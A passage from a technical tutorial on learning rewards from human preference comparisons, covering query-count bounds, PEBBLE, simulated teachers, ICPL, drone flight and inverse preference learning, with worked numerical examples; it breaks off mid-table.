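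The sizes of the rewards, as well as their order, matter when actions have uncertain outcomes. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a gamble leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. Suppose the good, neutral and bad outcomes are worth 1, 0 and −1. The gamble is then worth −0.8 on average, so the agent should play safe. If the good outcome is worth 20 instead, the ranking is the same, but the gamble is worth 1.1 on average and the agent should take it. A ranking of trajectories therefore can't determine which policy is better, but Bradley-Terry comparisons can. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, these comparisons are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where people made them.

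Gao and colleagues also fitted an ordinary reward network to four comparisons from this task, using 500 random seeds. The network predicted all four labels correctly in every run, but in almost half of the runs it gave the gamble a higher reward than the safe action. The labels only constrain the total reward over the two steps, so the network can assign that reward to either the choice or its outcome. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning might still find the right policy, because the rewards of the later states can compensate. Still, a reward network's accuracy on comparisons is poor evidence that its rewards for individual steps are correct.

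Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations if the environment changes. Suppose an icy step takes a robot left or right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for left and 0 for right, so both lead to the same behaviour, and demonstrations on the ice can't be used to distinguish them. But if someone clears the ice and the robot always ends up on the right, the step is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can leave the average reward of an action unconstrained wherever the dynamics have changed. A person who compares segments sees which outcome occurred and can judge each one separately. Comparisons still can't provide information about transitions that were impossible in the old environment.

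### Counting noiseless comparisons

In practice, data is limited because people have to provide the answers. Drago and colleagues count how many answers a learner needs in small tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The reward function is a table with an entry for each state-action pair at each step, so it has H × S × A entries. The learner may ask a person to compare any two sequences of state-action pairs. If the two sequences differ at only one step, the answer directly ranks two entries of the table.

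Suppose first that the person's choices are noiseless and the learner has to pick all its queries in advance. It then needs

$$\frac{H \cdot SA(SA-1)}{2}$$

comparisons in the worst case, which means comparing every pair of entries at every step. The learner can't leave any pair out, because those two entries could turn out to be neighbours in the ranking, and no other comparison shows which of two neighbours is higher.

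If the learner can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, it can skip many comparisons. Once the person has preferred a to b and b to c, the learner can infer that they prefer a to c. The problem becomes sorting, which gives a lower bound of order H·SA·log(SA). With 100 state-action pairs and a single step, choosing in advance takes 4,950 comparisons. There are 100! possible rankings and each answer gives at most one bit, so an adaptive learner needs at least log₂(100!), or about 525, in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, needs at most 573. The advantage of adapting grows with the size of the table. For 1,000 pairs, choosing in advance takes 499,500 comparisons, while the lower bound for an adaptive learner is about 8,530.

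Drago and colleagues call the adaptive version "online" because the learner uses earlier answers to choose its next query. The agent doesn't have to be training at the same time. Learning preferences during reinforcement learning makes this kind of adaptation possible, but a system that picks random pairs of recent clips makes little use of it.

With more than one step, a perfect ranking at each step isn't enough to rank whole trajectories. If one trajectory is better at the first step and another is better at the second, which one has the higher total reward depends on the sizes of the two differences. The bounds cover only the comparisons needed to rank the entries within each step, so the full problem may require more.

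### The cost of a missing comparison

Drago and colleagues also prove that leaving out a single necessary query can produce the largest possible error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner knows the full ranking except for the order of two neighbouring entries, a and b. The true rewards could be 0 for a and 1 for b, but 1 for a and 0 for b would fit the answers equally well. A learner that picks the second option is wrong about both entries by the entire range.

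The theorem measures error as the distance between the rewards that fit the available answers and the nearest compatible rewards. By that measure, the construction seems to give an error of half the range, because rewards just below and just above 0.5 are in the correct order and differ from the learner's by only about 0.5. The error still doesn't shrink gradually as the learner approaches a full set of queries.

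This is a worst-case result, though. A learner that gives similar rewards to entries it can't rank would do much better when their true rewards are similar. Even a full set of noiseless answers doesn't guarantee accurate rewards. If the true rewards of a and b are 0.50 and 0.51, a learner that returns 0 and 1 has found a compatible reward, because it ranks them correctly.

### Why near-even comparisons are the most useful

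When choices are noisy, the inverse of the logistic function turns p, the probability that the person picks the first option, back into d, the difference in reward:

$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the learner knew these probabilities exactly, it would need only H(SA − 1) queries. For 100 state-action pairs and one step, that is 99 queries, which could compare the first pair with the second, the second with the third, and so on. Adding up the differences gives every reward up to an additive constant.

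In reality, the learner has to ask the same question repeatedly and estimate p from the answers. A small error in p becomes an error in d that is about 1/(p(1−p)) times as large. This factor is 4 when p = 0.5 and 101 when p = 0.99, so an error of 0.005 in the probability costs about 0.02 in reward at 0.5 and about 0.5 at 0.99. (The last figure is an approximation. The exact error is 0.41 if the estimate is too low and 0.70 if it is too high.)

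This overstates the disadvantage of lopsided comparisons, because the same number of answers gives a more precise estimate of p when p is close to 0 or 1. With n answers, the standard error of d is about 1/√(n·p(1−p)), which gives the last column of this table:

| Probability p | Reward difference d | Error in d if p is off by 0.005 | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
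| 0.50 | 0 | 0.02 | 10,000 |
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 12,700 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.06 | 27,800 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 253,000 |

A comparison with p = 0.99 therefore needs about 25 times as many answers as one with p = 0.5. Drago and colleagues prove a bound that grows with the square of 1/(p(1−p)), which would make the ratio about 640. The ratios differ because their proof uses the same margin of error for every probability.

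A set of queries is scored by its most lopsided comparison, using the smallest value of p(1−p) in the set, where p is the probability that one option is preferred to the other. This score can't exceed ¼. The best set is a chain that compares each state-action pair with the one just above it in reward. The learner can't identify this chain without knowing the rewards, so the algorithm has to search for it. It starts with every possible comparison between two state-action pairs and queries each remaining comparison once per round. It discards a comparison as soon as its estimates show, with high confidence, that the comparison doesn't belong in a near-optimal set.

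Drago and colleagues find it counterintuitive that near-even comparisons are best, since a strong preference might seem more informative, and they suggest that this may be a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model. A strong preference settles the order quickly but gives little information about the size of the difference, because a 99% preference is hard to distinguish from a 99.5% one, although the reward differences are 4.6 and 5.3. The advice to use near-even comparisons also assumes that people answer close questions exactly as the model predicts, but they may answer those questions least consistently.

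Chains also have a drawback, because errors add up along them. Suppose we use a fixed number of answers to estimate the difference between two options whose rewards are 4.6 apart. Comparing each with an option halfway between them gives roughly half the variance of comparing the two directly. Using a chain with nine evenly spaced options in between gives about four times the variance of the direct comparison.

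### How far these counts apply

The guarantees for noisy choices require enormous amounts of data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound for the complete algorithm is of order

$$\frac{S^4A^4H}{\varepsilon^2V^2}$$

where V is the score of the best chain and ε is the permitted error. For 100 state-action pairs, one step, an ε of 0.1 and the best possible V, this comes to more than 100 billion answers. Ordinary standard errors suggest about 200 million for the same accuracy if every comparison is nearly even. That is far fewer, but still impossible to collect from people.

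Drago and colleagues ran simulations on randomly generated tasks with 9, 25 or 49 state-action pairs and five steps. The policies computed from the recovered rewards were optimal or very nearly optimal, even when the permitted error was large. But finding a good chain took many rounds when the rewards were large, because more of the preferences were nearly certain. In the smallest tasks, at the strictest setting, raising the maximum reward from 1 to 5 increased the average from 4,300 rounds to about 191,000. Each average covers only five random tasks, and the number of rounds varied widely in the second case.

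Another limitation is the assumption that the learner can construct any trajectory. In a real environment, changing one of the walking robot's actions also changes the states that follow, so two trajectories that differ at only one step may not exist. Even if they do, the agent has to find a way to produce them. Drago and colleagues leave this problem, and the effort of generating the trajectories, to future work.

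A table is also the hardest case in one respect, because learning one entry provides no information about the others. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the only unknowns are the weights, one per feature. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show that relatively few comparisons are then enough, in principle, to generalise to all trajectories, although their comparisons also include how strongly the person prefers one trajectory to the other. Their argument uses a set with one more trajectory than there are features, which would be three routes in the garden with puddles and flowerbeds.

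If people's judgements of trajectories had no structure, such as a sum of rewards, each trajectory could have its own arbitrary score, and the learner would have to show the person every trajectory at least once. With 100 state-action pairs and five steps, there are 10 billion trajectories. Drago and colleagues give this as their reason for assuming a sum of rewards, even where it only approximates what people care about.

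### Finding a good policy without recovering the reward

The learner often doesn't need to recover the whole reward function. Suppose the 100 state-action pairs are 100 actions in a single state and choices are noiseless. Ranking all of them takes at least 525 comparisons in the worst case, but a knockout tournament finds the best action in 99. The tournament doesn't determine which action is second best, but the learner doesn't need that information to choose the best one.

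In longer tasks, the learner needs an accurate reward mainly in the states its policy visits. It must also know enough about the other states to be sure they aren't worth visiting, because an overestimated reward could draw the agent there, but it doesn't need to know exactly how bad they are. Drago and colleagues therefore expect that identifying the reward takes more queries than learning a policy.

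Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, choose comparisons with the final policy in mind. Their algorithm, PSPL, maintains one probability distribution over reward functions and another over the environment's dynamics, both initially based on an offline dataset. In each episode it

1. draws two guesses, each consisting of a reward function and a model of the dynamics;
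2. computes the best policy for each guess and runs both policies once;
3. asks a rater which of the two trajectories is better, and updates both distributions.

At the end, PSPL returns the best policy for the most probable guess. If two guesses have different rewards but the same best policy, PSPL runs that policy twice. It doesn't choose comparisons to resolve differences in reward that have no effect on the policy.

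Agnihotri and colleagues measure success by *simple regret*, the expected difference in return between the optimal policy and the final one, so poor returns during learning don't count. They prove a bound on this regret that shrinks roughly as 1/√K after K episodes and is lower if the offline data are likely to point to a good policy. The quality of those data depends on the rater, whom they describe with one number for how consistently the rater follows their own scores and another for how close those scores are to the true reward. The theory covers finite sets of states and actions with known features, and larger problems require an approximate version of the algorithm.

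Guarantees of this kind are possible even though comparisons can't determine the constant. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) avoids the constant by working with the probability that each trajectory is preferred to a reference trajectory. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) characterises all the rewards that produce the same comparison probabilities, then studies which guarantees are possible despite the ambiguity.

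Large rewards are a more serious obstacle. With a reward difference of R, the factor 1/(p(1−p)) equals e^R + 2 + e^(−R), so it grows exponentially, from about 101 when R is 4.6 to about 22,000 when R is 10. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains that earlier guarantees for comparable online algorithms also scaled exponentially with the maximum reward. This made them nearly useless for language models, where one answer is often clearly better than another and the Bradley-Terry model therefore implies a large difference in reward. The paper presents an algorithm called SE-POPO whose guarantee avoids this exponential dependence, disproving an earlier conjecture that it was unavoidable. The result is plausible because an agent choosing between two answers needs to know that one nearly always wins, but not whether it wins 99% or 99.99% of the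 time.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that choosing comparisons to improve the policy reduces the number of labels needed. *PILAF* (2025) presents a method for generating the pairs of language-model responses that annotators compare. In one set of experiments, the method reduced annotation and computing costs by over 40%. These experiments used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward network, and collected new comparisons after each pass through the data. But a trained reward model replaced the human annotators and also scored the final policies, so the saving with real people could differ.

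Learning only the policy takes fewer comparisons, but that saving is lost if the task changes, as it did for the garden robot when a wheelbarrow blocked the paving. Someone who trains a robot in simulation and then moves it to different hardware faces the same problem on a larger scale, and might reasonably collect extra comparisons of behaviour the current policy avoids. In a fixed environment, most of those comparisons would be wasted.

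## How does training work when the reward is a separate network?

Guarantees for noisy choices can call for millions of answers, yet people have taught simulated robots new behaviour with a few hundred, because a neural reward network generalises between similar clips. In the most common design, the reward network is separate from the policy, and the system trains both in a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the system stores the states and actions.
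2. The system cuts segments out of the stored trajectories and chooses pairs to compare.
3. A person, or a program standing in for one, labels each pair.
4. The system refits the reward network to the labels by minimising the cross-entropy loss.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the rewards that the network predicts.

The network supplies a reward at every step, as a hand-written function would, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy.

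### The 2017 system

Christiano and colleagues split training into three processes that ran asynchronously. One trained the policy and produced trajectories, one picked pairs of segments and sent them to a person to compare, and one fitted the reward network to the answers. The agent therefore kept training while people were labelling. People gave feedback on less than 1% of its experience.

The policy was trained with A2C on Atari games and TRPO on simulated robots. Both are *on-policy* algorithms, which learn from the current policy's latest behaviour and then discard that data. Christiano and colleagues expected such methods to cope better with a changing reward. They also gave TRPO a bonus for random variation in its actions, because otherwise it might explore too little after the reward changed.

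*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* trains three reward networks, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averages their outputs. It also normalises the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread, because the comparisons don't determine what constant to add to the rewards. This shift would risk making falling attractive if a fall ended the episode, since the agent could fall to avoid further negative rewards. In the paper's setup, a fall instead incurs a penalty that the agent has to learn about from the labels. The paper removed the early endings because ending an episode when the robot falls reveals part of the task.

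Their other change allowed for careless answers. The Bradley-Terry model implies that people almost never get an easy comparison wrong, but a tired rater can press the wrong key on any pair. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, which changes the predicted probability to

$$0.9\,\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + 0.05$$

Suppose the model gives a clip a 0.1% chance of being preferred and the person picks it anyway. The ordinary loss is 6.9, and its gradient pushes the two clips' total rewards towards each other with a magnitude of almost 1. With the allowance for mistakes, the loss is 3.0 and the gradient's magnitude is about 0.02, so one mistake on an obvious pair barely changes the learned reward.

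The human raters were mostly contractors with a short description of each task. For the one-legged hopper, for example, they had to choose the clip in which the robot moved further to the right, using its height to break ties. They took three to five seconds on average to answer. A quarter of the robot comparisons showed an untrained policy, and the rest were collected during training. For Atari, the reward networks trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new behaviour had enough weight.

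With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400 labels from a program that knew the true reward, they did slightly better than agents trained directly on that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it also rewards behaviour that usually leads to something good. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels were clearly better, apparently because the raters had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

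Results on Atari were more mixed. With 3,300 simulated labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. They learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. Training with 5,500 human labels often gave results similar to training with 3,300 simulated ones. With human labels, the Qbert agent failed to pass the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are hard to judge. On the racing game Enduro, agents trained with human labels did better than those trained on the game's own score, because an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes a car, and raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking one. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so only the large differences are informative.

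About 5,000 labels took five hours, which Christiano and colleagues priced at $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon save little money, although this depends on the agent having a simulator that is cheap to run.

### PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) changed how training starts and which algorithm trains the policy. A new policy acts almost at random, so the first comparisons provide little information. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combines preferences with expert demonstrations, which give the agent a better start but can be expensive to collect. PEBBLE instead lets the agent explore before anyone gives feedback.

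During this phase, the agent's reward is for variety. The aim is to maximise the *entropy* of the states it visits, which is high when it visits many different states about equally often. Computing this exactly would require the probability of every state, so PEBBLE uses the distance from the current state $s_t$ to its k-th nearest neighbour $s_t^k$ among all stored states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

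A state at distance 2 from that neighbour gets a reward of 0.7, and one at distance 0.1 gets −2.3, before PEBBLE rescales these values. The agent therefore learns to seek states unlike those it has already visited. After 10,000 steps it has still learned nothing about the task, but its clips differ enough for a person to prefer one to another.

PEBBLE then trains the policy with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), an *off-policy* algorithm. SAC stores every transition (s, a, r, s′) in a *replay buffer* and learns from random batches of it, so it can reuse each transition many times. It trains a critic to make the following error small:

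$$\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2, \qquad \bar V(s') = E_{a' \sim \pi}\big[\bar Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\big]$$

Here $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, and the α term adds a bonus for varied actions. The policy π then shifts towards actions with high Q-values, with the same bonus for variety.

The stored reward r came from the reward network that existed when the agent took the action. If a robot walked bent double early in training, the buffer might hold a reward of 0.8 for that step, while the network, after more comparisons, would now give it 0.2. A critic trained on the old rewards would learn from several reward functions at once. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the reward of every transition in the buffer each time it refits the reward network. This *relabelling* takes some computation but no new comparisons or interaction with the environment. It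 also replaces the exploration rewards, so transitions collected before the first comparison become training data for the task.

On the walking and running tasks, the system stopped for feedback every 20,000 steps. With a budget of 1,400 comparisons on the two-legged walker, it requested 140 each time. It then fitted three reward networks to all the answers so far, relabelled the buffer with the new rewards and continued training.

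Most of Lee and colleagues' results use a program that picks whichever segment has the higher true reward, and the results are averaged over ten runs. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC with the true reward on three tasks, in which a cheetah-like robot runs and a two-legged and a four-legged robot walk. The baseline, Preference PPO, is a version of the 2017 method that uses a newer on-policy algorithm, PPO. With the same number of comparisons, it did not match PPO with the true reward. Comparing each method with its own algorithm trained on the true reward is fairer than comparing the two methods' scores directly, because SAC and PPO perform differently even when both have the true reward.

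PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or sweeping an object into a hole, but it used many more comparisons, from 2,500 to 10,000 on four of the tasks and from 25,000 to 50,000 on the other two. At three to five seconds per answer, 50,000 comparisons would take one person between 42 and 69 hours. These results show that the algorithm can learn the tasks from comparisons, but they don't establish that teaching them this way is practical.

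To find out which changes mattered, Lee and colleagues trained the four-legged walker with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per version. Relabelling improved performance considerably, and adding the exploration phase made learning faster and the final policy better. The exploration phase also helped Preference PPO on both walking tasks, so it can help on-policy algorithms too. But they reported learning curves without final scores, and tested relabelling only on the four-legged walker.

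In the trials with human labels, the researchers judged one-second clips themselves, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 comparisons, the four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, and a hopper to do a backflip with 50. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for a backflip, but nobody compared the two methods directly on that task. In both cases, the people giving the labels had designed the algorithm.

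### Choosing which clips to compare

The buffer contains far more pairs than a person could judge. Ideally, the system would ask the question whose answer would improve the policy most, but it can't compute this, because it would have to consider every policy that might result. Lee and colleagues compared three simpler rules:

- *Uniform sampling* picks pairs at random.
- *Ensemble disagreement*, the rule from 2017, picks pairs for which the reward networks make the most different predictions.
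- *Entropy sampling* picks pairs for which the predicted probability is closest to one half.

Suppose the three networks give the first clip of a pair a 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 probability of being preferred. Their predictions differ, so more data could show which network is right. If all three predict 0.5, entropy sampling would still choose the pair, but disagreement sampling would not. The clips may be equally good, in which case a forced choice between them teaches the network little. But a comparison whose outcome the network can already predict with 99% confidence provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when both outcomes are equally likely.

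On the four-legged walker, again with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs, disagreement and entropy sampling both beat uniform sampling. They made no difference on the two-legged walker or the cheetah. On the arm tasks, they made little difference to closing a drawer or opening a window but generally helped on the four harder tasks. Christiano and colleagues had found that disagreement sampling sometimes made results worse than random choice. Choosing comparisons by disagreement or entropy seems worth the extra effort mainly when the task is hard. We can't tell how many labels it saves because the published comparisons are curves.

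Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on the four-legged walker in *B-Pref*, a set of standard tests for these algorithms, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000. They added a rule that chooses pairs as unlike each other as possible, so that the questions cover more kinds of behaviour. This rule did no better than uniform sampling and made selection slower. Disagreement and entropy again performed best. When the simulated teacher could declare ties, these two rules produced more ties than the others but still led to higher returns, so a question that ends in a tie can still be useful.

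The timing of the questions mattered less. In the B-Pref tests with a perfect teacher, asking more questions early or late in training brought no large gain over spreading them evenly. The 2017 system had asked more early.

### What simulated teachers leave out

A program that knows the true reward answers instantly and never gets a comparison wrong, which makes experiments cheap and repeatable. It also makes them too optimistic. The B-Pref tests therefore include five imperfect teachers, each with one flaw:

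| Teacher | Flaw |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Refuses to judge if both segments are poor |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a segment |

The stochastic teacher makes most of its errors on close pairs, while the mistaken teacher is just as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one. The myopic teacher multiplies a step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight.

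The skipping and equal teachers use a threshold that rises as the agent improves. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, a segment has 50, and the current policy earns a reward of 600 per episode. An average segment then earns 30, and the threshold is a tenth of that, or 3. The equal teacher calls a tie if the two segments' total rewards differ by less than 3, and the skipping teacher skips the pair if both totals are below 3.

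Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and Preference PPO with every teacher on two walking tasks and two arm tasks, with ten runs each. This time both algorithms had the exploration phase and disagreement sampling. PEBBLE still did better in most cases, especially on the arm tasks, so its advantage can't come only from exploration. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, equal and skipping teachers, and both often did badly with the two teachers that gave wrong answers.

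On the four-legged walker, the equal and skipping teachers were more useful than the perfect one. A likely reason the equal teacher helped more is that a perfect teacher must pick a winner even if the totals differ by 0.01, and the loss then pushes the two estimates apart as if the difference were large. A tie keeps the estimates close together, so the network learns something about the size of the difference as well as its direction.

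Lee and colleagues also tried to protect PEBBLE against the mistaken teacher by replacing each label of 1 or 0 with 0.95 or 0.05. This barely helped in their test, which used the two-legged walker, 500 comparisons and five runs. They describe the change as following the 2017 method, but that method changes the model to allow for random answers instead of softening the labels. With softened labels, the gradient from a wrong answer on an obvious pair is still about 0.95, compared with 0.02 when the model allows for random answers. The result therefore doesn't show that the 2017 method's allowance for random answers fails.

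These teachers read the reward from the simulator instead of watching video, so they can't overlook a collision or misunderstand a game. Human raters can't see the torques in a robot's joints, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties on torque from their tasks. Their contractors also worked at uneven rates, which may have concentrated the labels on narrow stretches of training, and different contractors labelling the same run may have applied different standards. A program that flips one answer in ten reproduces none of these problems. It also can't give better guidance than the true reward, as the raters did on Ant and Enduro. Later work still uses these teachers. *RIME* (2024), which is about learning from noisy preferences, takes its perfect, equal and mistaken teachers from B-Pref.

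### Rewards as trees and as code

The loop also works with other kinds of reward function. Bewley and colleagues used a decision tree, which sorts steps into leaves by simple rules, such as whether an aircraft is above a certain height. Every step in a leaf gets the same reward. They first estimated a score for each trajectory from the comparisons. They then set each leaf's reward to the average score per step of the trajectories that pass through it, weighted by the number of steps each trajectory spends there. If a leaf contains 30 steps from a trajectory that scores 1.0 per step and 10 from one that scores 0.2, its reward is 0.8.

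The algorithm adds whichever rule most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, then prunes rules that contribute little. It grows a new tree after every batch of labels, because extending the old one preserved early mistakes. On simulated aircraft-handling tasks, trees with about 20 leaves were broadly competitive with neural networks. A person can read a tree of that size and see what the agent gets rewarded for, which is impossible with a network.

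In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4 write the reward function as code. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the environment's code, then writes six reward functions. The system trains a separate policy on each, and a person watches videos of the policies and picks the best and worst. GPT-4 then uses those choices to write six more functions. Five rounds take 49 comparisons.

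A comparison of ICPL with PEBBLE on nine simulated tasks used simulated choices and reported the best of five runs. On the Ant task, PEBBLE scored 6.0 with 49 comparisons and 8.5 with 15,000, while ICPL scored 12.0 with 49. On a task where a robotic hand turns an object, PEBBLE scored about 0.25 with 15,000 comparisons, while ICPL scored 13.2.

Much of this advantage comes from what the language model learned before receiving feedback. When it wrote the same number of reward functions without feedback, the best scored 9.4 on Ant and 9.5 with the hand, which beat PEBBLE. Preferences added a smaller improvement. They mattered more for making a humanoid jump like a person, a task that is hard to define. With one volunteer's choices, the humanoid learned to bend both legs and push off, and 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred its jump to the best one produced without feedback.

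Saving labels this way also takes more computation. Five rounds require 30 complete training runs, and participants waited several hours between rounds. PEBBLE trains one policy throughout, so the next query can come much sooner.

### Acrobatic drone flight

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, used the training loop to teach a drone to fly continuous vertical loops. They also wrote a reward by hand that favours speed along a circle and penalises leaving the circle's plane or giving jerky commands. They used this reward as both the baseline and the simulated teacher.

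Their method, REC, has five reward networks for the drone and uses their disagreement inside the preference model. At each step, it treats the reward as normally distributed, with the mean and standard deviation of the five predictions. Adding up the steps gives each clip σ a total with mean μ(σ) and standard deviation s(σ), and the predicted preference is

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(\sigma^1) - \mu(\sigma^2)}{\sqrt{s(\sigma^1)^2 + s(\sigma^2)^2}}\right)$$

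where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that the first clip wins 92% of the time. With standard deviations of 2, the prediction is 64%.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the randomness comes from the person's inconsistency, but here it comes from the networks' uncertainty. More labels should reduce that uncertainty, though they don't make the person more consistent. If the networks agreed completely, the model would treat every answer as certain. REC prevents this with an extra loss term that keeps the average standard deviation near a target. The sum also assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which seems doubtful because a network that overrates one moment of a loop will probably overrate the next.

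REC adds a random bonus to the reward wherever the networks' predictions differ, so the drone explores manoeuvres whose reward is uncertain. Before each refit, it also tests the networks on the newest labels and restarts the worst one from scratch. REC trains the policy with PPO after an exploration phase like PEBBLE's.

Merk and colleagues added these parts one at a time, using 1,000 simulated labels and three seeds. They also tested them on the two-legged walker. Scores are the best reached during training, with the standard deviation across seeds:

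| Version | Walker | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the hand-written reward | 930.7 ± 12.0 | 432.4 ± 190.8 |
| Preference PPO | 719.0 ± 9.3 | 238.9 ± 157.5 |
| With the new preference model | 777.5 ± 66.2 | 281.0 ± 187.4 |
| With the exploration bonus as well | 829.4 ± 55.5 | 153.9 ± 174.2 |
| With restarts as well (full REC) | 815.1 ± 43.3 | 382.4 ± 80.8 |

REC reached 88% of the hand-written reward's score on the drone, and Preference PPO reached 55%. With only three seeds, that gap is about 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence. The gap on the walker is smaller in points but much clearer. Merk and colleagues credit the preference model and the exploration bonus with the largest gains, but on the drone the bonus lowered the score, and the big improvement came only with the restarts.

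They then replaced the simulated teacher with the person who had designed the hand-written reward. This annotator looked at 1,064 pairs and gave 1,000 usable labels. The whole process, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The annotator also chose which version of the policy to keep, so this run has no score to compare with the others. All the policies, including this one, flew loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training.

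Excluding ties, the annotator agreed with the hand-written reward on only 60.7% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula misses qualities such as smoothness and timing. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement could be the annotator's own inconsistency, especially since the system favours pairs on which its networks' predictions differ. Having the annotator judge some pairs twice would have helped to separate the two explanations. Either way, the 88% measures how well REC recovered a formula that its own designer often disagreed with, so it is weak evidence of how good the flying looked. In their last test, they replaced the formula with human comparisons alone, kept the same settings, and taught the drone to fly a vertical figure of eight, which it also did on the real aircraft.

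## How can the reward be recovered from the value function instead?

Systems like PEBBLE train a reward network and a critic that learns from the network's output, so errors in the reward spread to the Q-function and then to the policy. Hejna and Sadigh observed that, for a fixed policy, the Q-function contains all the information in the reward function. IPL therefore drops the reward network and calculates the reward from the Q-function.

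### Solving the Bellman equation for the reward

The Q-function of a policy satisfies the *Bellman equation*, under which an action is worth its reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, E_{s'}[V(s')]$$

Here V(s′) is the expected return from the next state s′, which is the average of Q over the actions the policy would take there. Reinforcement learning normally starts with r and solves for Q. Moving the last term to the other side gives r in terms of Q:

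$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, E_{s'}[V(s')]$$

This rule for turning a Q-function into a reward function is the *inverse Bellman operator*, and $r_Q$ is the implicit reward.

For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function and vice versa. To see why, suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and write Q and r as vectors with one entry per state-action pair. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that one pair follows another under the policy. Then r = (I − γP)Q, so Q determines r. Going the other way requires the inverse of I − γP. It exists because each row of P sums to 1 and γ is below 1, so this series converges:

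$$Q = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \dots$$

The series is simply the definition of the Q-function.

IPL puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry model. The estimated total of a segment σ becomes

$$\hat R_Q(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \big( Q(s_t,a_t) - \gamma\, E_{s'}[V(s')] \big)$$

The cross-entropy loss stays the same, but its gradient now changes the Q-function directly.

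### A robot with two states

Suppose a robot is either down or up. Resting always leaves it down, pushing always leaves it up, and γ is 0.9. Under its policy of pushing every time, V is 8 when it is down and 10 when it is up.

| State | Action | Q-value | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Rest | 7.2 | 7.2 − 0.9 × 8 = 0 |
| Down | Push | 8 | 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1 |
| Up | Rest | 7.2 | 7.2 − 0.9 × 8 = 0 |
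| Up | Push | 10 | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 |

These Q-values imply a reward of −1 for getting up, 1 for staying up and 0 for resting. The calculation depends on the policy. If the robot always rested, V would be 7.2 in both states, and the same Q-values would imply rewards of 1.52 for getting up, 3.52 for staying up and 0.72 for resting.

Now a person compares two clips. In the first, the robot gets up and stays up. In the second, it starts upright, lies down and stays down. Both clips have a total of 0, so the model predicts a 50% chance that the person picks the first one. The person does pick it. One step of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.1 and V held fixed, adds 0.05 to the Q-value of each of the two actions in the first clip and subtracts 0.05 from each in the second. The totals become 0.1 and −0.1, and the prediction rises to 55%.

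V is now out of date, because always pushing is worth 8.05 when the robot is down and 10.05 when it is up. Updating V lowers all four implicit rewards by 0.045, even though the person hasn't answered another question. The prediction stays at 55% because both clips lose the same amount, but in other cases updating V can change the predictions too.

### Fitting preferences while improving the policy

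A Q-function can fit the person's choices perfectly and still belong to a bad policy. The following three Q-functions all imply the rewards 0, −1, 0 and 1, so they make the same predictions about every comparison:

| Policy | Down, rest | Down, push | Up, rest | Up, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rests | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rests when down, pushes when up | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Always pushes | 7.2 | 8 | 7.2 | 10 |

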